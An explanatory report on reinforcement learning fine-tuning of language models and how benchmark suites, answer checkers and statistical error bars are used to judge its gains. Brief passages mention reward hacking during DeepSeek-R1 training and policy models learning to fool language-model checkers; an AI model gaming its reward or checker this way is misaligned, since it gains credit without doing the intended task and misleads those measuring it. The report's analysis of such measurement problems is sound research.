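# Benchmark suites for evaluating reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

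## What is reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and what is a benchmark suite for?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning (RL fine-tuning) is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which gives it wide knowledge but little tendency to answer questions. During RL fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-rated outputs more likely. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT made RL fine-tuning a standard way to turn such a model into an assistant. Since 2024, developers have also relied on it to improve performance in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

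To find out whether the training helped, developers use a benchmark suite, a collection of tests with fixed questions and scoring rules, to compare the model before and after training. The conclusions they can draw depend a good deal on how the training works.

### One training step

A training question might be "What is 3/4 minus 1/4?", with 1/2 in the answer key. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the training software collects four of them. A checking program gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the key and 0 to the rest. In this example, one of the four answers matches.

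One common method for turning these rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This score is called the advantage. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right answer more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, with a limit on how far a single update can go.

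If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73, because a success counts for more when it is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. In practice, the model therefore learns from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

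Repeated many thousands of times, such updates can carry a model a long way from where it began. Most recipes therefore charge a price for distance, and the quantity they try to make as large as possible is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer from the model being trained, π, and r(x, y) is the reward. E stands for the average over prompts and sampled answers. π₀ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that π produces, and it is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. An answer that the reference model gives one time in a hundred and the trained model gives one time in ten contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it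 is sampled. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β penalizes divergence from the reference model more heavily.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers used the penalty to limit over-optimisation against the trained model that scored answers. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. The penalty also seems to protect abilities outside the reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) lowered the penalty's weight, β, in their work on *Tülu 3*, a fully documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model moved further from its reference, and as it did, average scores across their benchmark suite typically fell.

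Recipes differ in how strongly they keep the model close to the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) dropped the penalty to allow more exploration. So the reference in the formula is not always the starting model, meaning the model before the RL fine-tuning under study. Any claimed gain is measured against the starting model.

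### Where the training signal comes from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual alternative, trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. It uses no reward and makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. The developer needs a good answer to every prompt before training starts, whereas RL fine-tuning uses answers the model itself produced and needs only a way to tell better ones from worse ones.

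In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, so that the difference between two outputs' scores represents the log-odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score the outputs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the judgements used to train the reward model often conflicted.

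Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the term, kept the RLHF objective and changed only the source of the reward. An answer earned 10 points if the program verified it as correct and 0 otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 training prompts were split evenly between mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

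A finished model has often been trained with all of these methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assigns each a rough role: SFT teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference training mostly shapes style, and RLVR raises performance where a program can verify the result. One stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined rule-based rewards for mathematics and code with rewards from preference models for general requests. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the designers intended.

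### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the outputs. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. A benchmark suite is the set of benchmarks on which developers report results for a model or training method.

The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. Where the right answer is known in advance, developers use an answer checker, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe as a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. For code, developers usually run the submitted program against unit tests, which are small trials with known correct results. A checker can reject a correct answer. If the reference is "1/2", for example, a checker that compares answers as strings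 of characters will reject "0.5". Lambert and colleagues found that reported scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, could rise by up to 10 points when their checker looked for the final answer in three ways instead of one.

During training, the same flaw changes the model as well as the score. If one of the three answers marked wrong in the arithmetic example had been 0.5, GRPO would have made a correct answer less likely.

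Letters and summaries have no answer key, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the benchmark reports how often the tested model wins, corrected for answer length. Judges have biases, and Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recommend using a checking program wherever one exists, in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

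Because a model's answers vary randomly, developers also have to decide how many to collect per question. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled answer. Avg@k is the mean of that accuracy over k samples, which makes it steadier. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of one 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Single runs scored from 56.7% to 80.0%, while the running mean settled near 69%.

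Both measures differ from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), one model scores 33.3% on AIME 2025 by avg@4 and 46.7% by pass@4, from the same four attempts at each problem. Labels in published tables are also inconsistent. *DeepSeek-R1* labels its AIME results pass@1 but computes them as the mean over 64 answers per question, which is avg@64 in this report's terms.

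### Three uses of a suite

Developers use benchmark suites to choose a checkpoint, compare training methods, and support claims about the finished model. Scores that are adequate for one of these purposes can be poor evidence for another.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training, and the last one is not always the best. Lambert and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. Some of their runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, above the 87.6% of the model they released, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. A suite used to choose checkpoints only has to rank closely related models correctly and take little enough compute to run repeatedly.

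Comparing training methods requires more control, since a difference in scores could come from the data, the starting model or the amount of tuning. The same team trained one early SFT model, which averaged 55.7 across their development tests, on one preference dataset with several algorithms. The best setting of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, raised the average to 57.3. The best run of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, ended at 55.5. DPO therefore ranked higher under those conditions. In a later comparison, the team acknowledged that more computation or tuning might improve PPO's scores, and they preferred DPO partly because it needed less computation.

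Claims about the finished model are harder to support, because the development scores are likely to overstate its ability. Developers chose the checkpoint, data and algorithm that raised those scores. Lambert and colleagues set aside a second group of benchmarks and did not look at the scores on them until development was over. This group covered every skill in their suite except safety.

Even with unseen tests, a claim can be much broader than the evidence for it. *DeepSeek-R1* states in its abstract that "the reasoning abilities of LLMs can be incentivized through pure reinforcement learning". Its main evidence is a rise on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 to about 23 of the 30 problems on average. That is a very large gain, and the paper also reports results in competitive programming and graduate-level science. But the AIME gain is a difference between two scores on particular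 questions, each with a short answer that a program can check. "Reasoning abilities" also covers problems the model was never given, including kinds that have no answer key. Extending the claim to those problems requires an argument, beyond the scores themselves, that the tested questions represent them.

### When the reward and the test match

The inference is weakest when the benchmark scores the same thing that training rewarded. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3 is a clear example, because Lambert and colleagues documented both the training and the evaluation. They trained on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, with example solutions in the prompt, as in the evaluation. For MATH, they also used the evaluation's rules for matching answers. Their instruction prompts used the same set of constraints as IFEval. The table shows selected results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

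| Benchmark | What it tests | Same kind of task in the reward? | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | yes | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | checkable instructions | yes | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | general requests, LLM judge | no | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | no | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | no | 56.1 | 55.0 |
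| Safety | average of six tests, mainly of refusing harmful requests | no | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | | | 64.4 | 64.8 |

All three targeted scores rose on questions the model had not been trained on, so it had learned something that extends to new problems of the same kind. The scores outside the reward moved in both directions, some by so little that chance could explain the change. A reader could not have predicted the drop in safety from the first three rows or seen it in the average, which rose by 0.4 points.

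*DeepSeekMath* treats GSM8K and MATH as in-domain, because the reinforcement learning used questions related to them, and all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain. The trained model improved on both groups, but the out-of-domain benchmarks were also mathematics tests, so the result concerns only transfer within mathematics.

A score on a targeted benchmark can leave out large differences between models, as two of DeepSeek's models show. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by RLVR alone, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, 46.6% on IFEval and 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The final DeepSeek-R1, after further stages that included SFT and preference rewards, scored 79.8%, 83.3% and 87.6% on the same benchmarks. The two models are less than two points apart on AIME, so they would have looked nearly equal on a suite made up of mathematics competitions. R1-Zero never had the supervised stage that normally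 teaches a model to follow instructions, so its low scores on the other two benchmarks do not show that reinforcement learning damaged anything.

A test can also differ from the reward on purpose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers prioritise helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A model can score badly on such an evaluation even when training has produced exactly the behaviour that was rewarded.

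## What do the commonly used benchmarks measure?

Researchers working on RLVR mostly choose tests that closely resemble the reward, the reverse of what OpenAI did with InstructGPT. They typically train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, then report its accuracy on other such problems. Some add a science or programming test. For models trained to use tools, researchers now also add agent benchmarks, in which the model has to carry out a task on a computer.

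### The usual suite

The item counts below for GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench come from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025).

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Items | Answer format | Scoring rule | What a correct item establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 1,320 | number | match with the key | the result of a few steps of arithmetic is right |
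| MATH-500 | high-school competitions | 500 | number or expression | equivalence to the key | the final result is right |
| AMC 2023 | American high-school competition | 40 | number, with the original options removed | match with the key | the final result is right |
| AIME 2024 and later | harder competition for strong AMC entrants | 30 a year | whole number from 0 to 999 | match with the key | the final result is right, and a lucky guess is unlikely |
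| Minerva Math | university courses in science and mathematics | 272 | number or formula | equivalence to the key | the final result is right |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad-level competitions | 674 | number, expression or several values | equivalence to the key | the final result is right, with no proof required |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | one of four options | match with the right letter | the model picked the right option, which guessing does 25% of the time |
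| LiveCodeBench | programming contests | grows with each release | program | passes every hidden test | the program works on the inputs tested |
| SWE-bench Verified | bug reports and requests from Python projects | 500 | change to existing code | passes the project's tests | the change satisfies those tests |
| Terminal-Bench | jobs done at a command line | 89 in version 2.0 | final state of a computer | passes test scripts | the computer ended in an acceptable state |
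| tau-bench | simulated airline and shop customer service | 165 | database changes and messages | match with the intended final state | the agent made the right changes |

Benchmarks with the same name can contain different problems. The AMC set in *EchoRL* (2026) has 83 problems from two years of the competition, so its AMC score is not comparable with one from the 40-problem set. *LEEPS* (2026) uses only the 581 OlympiadBench problems that have a single answer.

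One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so researchers usually sample many answers to each problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) reports avg@32 on AIME and AMC, but pass@1 on the larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

### How a program marks an answer

In one problem from the 2015 AIME, the solver considers every set of 1,000 numbers chosen from the whole numbers 1 to 2015 and averages the smallest numbers from all the sets. The average is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, and the answer is p + q.

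Any selection leaves out 1,015 numbers. They fall into 1,001 gaps, some of which may be empty: one before the smallest chosen number, 999 between neighbouring chosen numbers, and one after the largest. By symmetry, every gap has the same average length, 1015/1001. The smallest chosen number is one more than the length of the first gap, so its average is 1 + 1015/1001 = 2016/1001, or 288/143 in lowest terms. The answer is 288 + 143 = 431.

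The question asks for p + q because every AIME answer has to be a whole number, which also makes the answer very easy for a program to check. Researchers normally tell the model to write its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, describe a simple marking program for GSM8K. It finds the last boxed expression in the output, removes commas, currency symbols and units from the reference answer, and compares the two. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Applied to the AIME problem, the same rule would give these marks:

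| End of the model's output | Mark |
|---|---|
| 431 in a box, after the argument above | 1 |
| 431 in a box, after guessing the formula from a small case | 1 |
| 431 in the text, with no box | 0 |
| 288/143 in a box | 0 |
| 3017 in a box, from adding 2016 and 1001 without reducing the fraction | 0 |
| "I don't know" in a box | 0 |

The second row shows a realistic shortcut. A model that tries choosing two numbers from 1 to 3 finds that the smaller one averages 4/3. It might then guess the general formula (n + 1)/(k + 1), where k is how many numbers are chosen from 1 to n. The formula is right, but the model has not established why. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models often reach correct answers through flawed intermediate steps, and describes most mathematics benchmarks as coarse signals of reasoning ability. The problem seems most serious for OlympiadBench, since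 a human olympiad grader would give most of the credit for the proof.

The last two rows get the same mark, although a person relying on the model would much rather see "I don't know" than a wrong number. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. The program also ignores everything outside the box, so a response that sounds certain without justification scores the same as one that warns the reader of a doubtful step, if their boxed answers match. Shi and colleagues made an unanswerable version of this AIME problem by replacing the numbers 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". The usual suite contains only answerable questions, so it cannot reward a model for recognizing that a question has no answer.

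### When the checker is wrong

Many other kinds of answer have the same problem as 1/2 and 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and of 3 hours and 180 minutes. *TinyV* (2025) lists even more trivial mismatches, in which a checker rejected an answer because of the spaces around an equals sign, or because the model wrote ∞ where the answer key had +∞.

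Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge answers to mathematics problems. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, labelled them with GPT-4o, and confirmed on a sample of 1,000 that its labels agreed closely with human ones. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set.

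The checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems with more complicated answers, so the errors distort comparisons between models. The errors also affect training. When the team added a small language model to re-examine answers the rules had rejected, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. Some other language-model checkers were easy for the model in training to fool, so better accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not guarantee a better reward.

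*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for the checkers themselves. It has 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response, all labelled by people. A checker that guessed at random would therefore score 50%.

| Type of answer | Math-Verify (rules) | gpt-oss-120b (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6 | 98.0 |
| Expression | 75.6 | 94.8 |
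| Multiple choice | 55.0 | 99.2 |
| Text | 51.6 | 91.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 95.9 |

Math-Verify, a widely used program for comparing mathematical answers, does barely better than chance on text answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a strong judge model, fell from 95.8% to 78.9% without the answer key. Even with the key, judges made mistakes on unsimplified formulas and on answers that listed several values in a different order from the key.

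A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses that Yan and colleagues selected because language models disagreed on them. The best judges reached 87.9% accuracy, while the rule-based Math-Verify reached 76.0% and GPT-4o 72.6%. Math-Verify's lead over GPT-4o does not show that rules work well on difficult cases. About 71% of the responses are incorrect, so a program that rejected everything would score 71%. The selection method also puts language-model judges at a disadvantage.

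A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that specialised training does not solve the problem. It contains 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics and three sciences, with long responses from a reasoning model. Given the full responses, four versions of xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct answers in mathematics, but at least 94% in chemistry.

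These results matter much less for AIME than for OlympiadBench or Minerva Math, where answers can be formulas. They matter most when researchers use a mathematics checker in other subjects. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted just 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct across many subjects. Gemini will have made some mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

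A checker can also fail by looking for the answer in the wrong place. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The starting model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the model after RL fine-tuning put B in a box. A checker that reads only boxes marks the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, this checker showed a gain of 30.6 points from RL fine-tuning. On the same outputs, a checker that also read answers stated in the text showed a gain of 9.8 points, and a third, which was better at picking out option letters, showed a gain of 1.0.

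Lyu repeated the comparison on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. On average, 82% of the gain measured by the public checkers disappeared when one checker read both kinds of answer. When language models read the full responses instead, the figure was 77%. The reduction was close to zero for box-only checkers on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers, and about 2% on a 32-billion-parameter pair. Lyu also generated the outputs with new prompts, so 82% is not an estimate of the error in any published result. Still, these findings are a good reason to score the starting model's outputs with a second checker before claiming that mathematics training helped outside mathematics.

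### Code and agent tests

Code benchmarks grade answers with test cases instead of an answer key. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and runs each submitted program on hidden inputs. It also records when each problem was published, so researchers can reduce the risk of contamination by testing a model only on problems published after its training data ended.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's ordinary work. The model receives a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before anyone addressed it, and must edit the code to resolve it. The scoring program then runs tests that failed before the human programmer's fix, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass. Successors such as SWE-bench Pro require larger changes.

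Unit tests have the same weakness as answer checkers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects in training. A code change can also pass every test but be hard to read or break something no test covers.

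In Terminal-Bench, the model types commands into a computer to complete a job such as building a program or configuring a server, and scripts check the result. In tau-bench, a second language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent has to follow a written company policy and use tools that alter a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state, so an agent can be rude and still succeed. Tau-bench also reports the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is much stricter than pass@k and more relevant to a company that needs every customer handled correctly.

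Agent benchmarks measure a model together with its harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). Researchers therefore need to run the starting model and the fine-tuned model in the same harness to attribute a gain to RL fine-tuning.

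### Why so many papers use the same tests

The same five mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) appear in the suites of Huang and colleagues, *EchoRL*, *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026). Huang and colleagues add GSM8K, and the two 2026 papers add AIME 2025.

Benchmarks use short answers partly because a program can mark thousands of them almost for free, whereas grading proofs takes experts or a capable judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) already needs such a program to compute its rewards. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization*, for example, uses essentially the same rule to assign rewards as one would use to mark a mathematics benchmark.

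The training data also come from the same competitions as the tests. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) trains on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and tests on MATH-500, which is drawn from its 5,000 test problems. DeepScaleR, the training set that Shi and colleagues used, contains AIME problems from 1984 to 2023 and AMC problems from before 2023. The first contests it leaves out are AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Their questions are new to a training run on DeepScaleR, but they share the style, subject matter and answer format of the training problems.

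Some papers separate training from testing even less. *Beyond the Mean* evaluates each method regularly during training and reports the checkpoint with the best combined accuracy on its five test sets, so those sets helped to choose the model as well as to measure it. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on AIME 2024 and then reported a rise on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 26.7%. Their method rewards the model's own confidence and uses no answer key, so the model could not simply learn the answers. But because it was trained on those same problems, the results on MATH-500 and other sets are better evidence of a general improvement.

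Papers also reuse familiar benchmarks because dropping one would prevent comparison with earlier results on it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* takes its list of benchmarks from a previous paper, and *GEOALIGN* (2026) describes its tests as the ones commonly used for Alibaba's Qwen-Math models. *R^3* (2026) compares its scores with those of older models, but leaves a blank where one of them has no Minerva result.

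Scores on the same benchmark are often less comparable than the shared name suggests. For MATH-500, *LEEPS* generates one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, while *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) averages over four sampled answers. *MGE-PO* (2026) reports that it has no record of its prompt templates, grading program versions, answer extraction rules or the exact questions used. Few papers disclose such gaps, and without those details readers can't tell how much of the difference between two papers' scores comes from the models.

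AI companies use a much wider range of benchmarks to describe finished models. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Researchers studying RLVR methods seem to use the narrow suite more out of habit than because other benchmarks are unavailable.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. Akhtar and colleagues turn this into an index based on the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of test items, n:

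S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

SE estimates the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores. If the gap is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. For example, if the best model scores 98% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 96%, SE is about 5.1 points and S is about 0.86, which the paper classes as high saturation.

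By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on their formula for the standard error, which divides by √n instead of the usual n to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. Dividing by n would make SE in the example 1.1 points and S only 0.03, which counts as low. When they tested this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order barely changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

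The mathematics tests in the usual suite are too easy to measure much about the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic report no MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The paper rightly warns that a company may leave out a test for reasons other than its being too easy. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and a model that can solve those should be able to solve high-school competition problems easily.

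Comparisons of frontier models have moved to newer tests. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a combined index. It highlighted results on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, and CritPt v2, which covers reasoning in physics. Scores for coding agents also still differ. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 70 on its coding-agent index and GPT-6 Astra 67, each in its own company's harness. Rankings can also change with the subject. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software by 164 to 167.

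Most RLVR papers study much smaller models, for which the older tests still have some use. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a rule-based checker:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 15.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 37.5 | 11.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
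| AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 25.4 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 14.0 |

Even here, GSM8K scores are close to the maximum, while the other five benchmarks leave plenty of room for improvement. Since the average gives each benchmark equal weight, AIME and AMC account for almost half of the total gain, although they contain only 70 of the roughly 2,800 questions. As scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 approach the maximum, a growing share of any average improvement will have to come from these very small tests.

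A test can also be too hard to be informative. Li, Skripkin and colleagues report that their training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 21.4% to 24.1% on GPQA Diamond. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so neither figure is evidence that the model knows any graduate-level science.

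## When is a gain larger than the noise?

Scores on tests as small as AIME and AMC can vary by several points through chance alone, depending on which answers the model samples and which questions are on the test. A gain is evidence of improvement only if it is clearly larger than this variation and the researchers measured the starting model as carefully as the trained one.

### The standard error of a score

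Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Its mark on that question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average mark is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For n independent questions, the variances add up to n·p(1 − p). Accuracy is the total mark divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the accuracy is therefore p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

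SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 50% on the 30 problems of AIME has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. A score of 75% on MATH-500 has a standard error of √(0.1875/500), or 1.9 points. A measured score should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time, which is 18 points either way on AIME and 3.8 on MATH-500. The factor of 1.96 is only approximate for a test as short as AIME.

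A gain is a difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

When two models both score near 50% on AIME, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 12.9 points. A gain would have to exceed 25 points, or about eight problems, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On MATH-500, with both models near 75%, the standard error is 2.7 points and the threshold is 5.4 points.

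### Noise from answers and noise from questions

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines them as drawn from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. AIME's problems are not a random sample, but anyone who uses the score as evidence about competition mathematics in general is treating them roughly as one.

Miller then splits the noise in two. Let x be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Some questions are easier than others, so x varies, and a different set of 30 problems would give a different score. The model's answers to each question also vary. With K sampled answers per question, the variance of the accuracy is

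( Var(x) + E[ x(1 − x) ] / K ) / n

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's worked example, x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. For a 30-question test, those values give the following errors, in percentage points.

| Answers per question | Spread between repeats on the same 30 questions | Standard error for questions of this kind |
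|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| no limit | 0 | 5.3 |

With 64 answers per problem, a repeat of the evaluation will land within a point or two of the first result. The score is still a poor estimate of how the model would do on next year's AIME, because it rests on only 30 problems. Miller warns against treating the 64 × 30 answers as 1,920 independent observations, which would hide this uncertainty by giving a standard error of 1.1 points. Treating related questions as independent also understates the standard error. The multilingual test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages. In one of Miller's examples, accounting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

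Making the model deterministic does not help either. *WinDOM* (2026), which trained small models to operate computer screens, always took the most likely next token during evaluation and reported three repeats that each scored exactly 278 out of 510. This removed the answer noise but not the noise from the choice of questions, which may have grown. If the model in Miller's example always gave its likelier answer to a true-or-false question, every x would become 0 or 1. Var(x) would triple to 1/4, and the standard error on 30 questions would return to 9.1 points.

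Question noise is irrelevant if only the specific questions matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of famous open problems. If a model settled P versus NP, nobody would object that the sample size was one. Most benchmarks, however, are of interest for the ability behind the score, so Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on the variation between repeated runs, which leaves out question noise.

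### Comparing models on the same questions

The thresholds of 25 and 5.4 points assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. In practice both models usually answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard, so a hard set of questions lowers both scores and affects the difference much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting the marks question by question and calculating the standard error from those differences. In terms of variances,

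Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions.

Suppose a starting model answers 375 of the 500 MATH-500 questions correctly and the trained model answers 390, a gain of 3 points. The unpaired standard error is 2.7 points, so the gain is not significant. The paired standard error depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. If training turned 35 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the gain just reaches significance. If those counts were 95 and 80, roughly what two unrelated models would produce, the standard error is 2.6 points. The average scores are the same in both cases, so readers cannot calculate the paired standard error from a table of scores. Researchers have to calculate it themselves or publish the results for each question.

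Wang measured these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of a single model's score. A reader who has only the published averages can use this rule to estimate the smallest significant gain, which is about 18 points on AIME and 3.8 on MATH-500.

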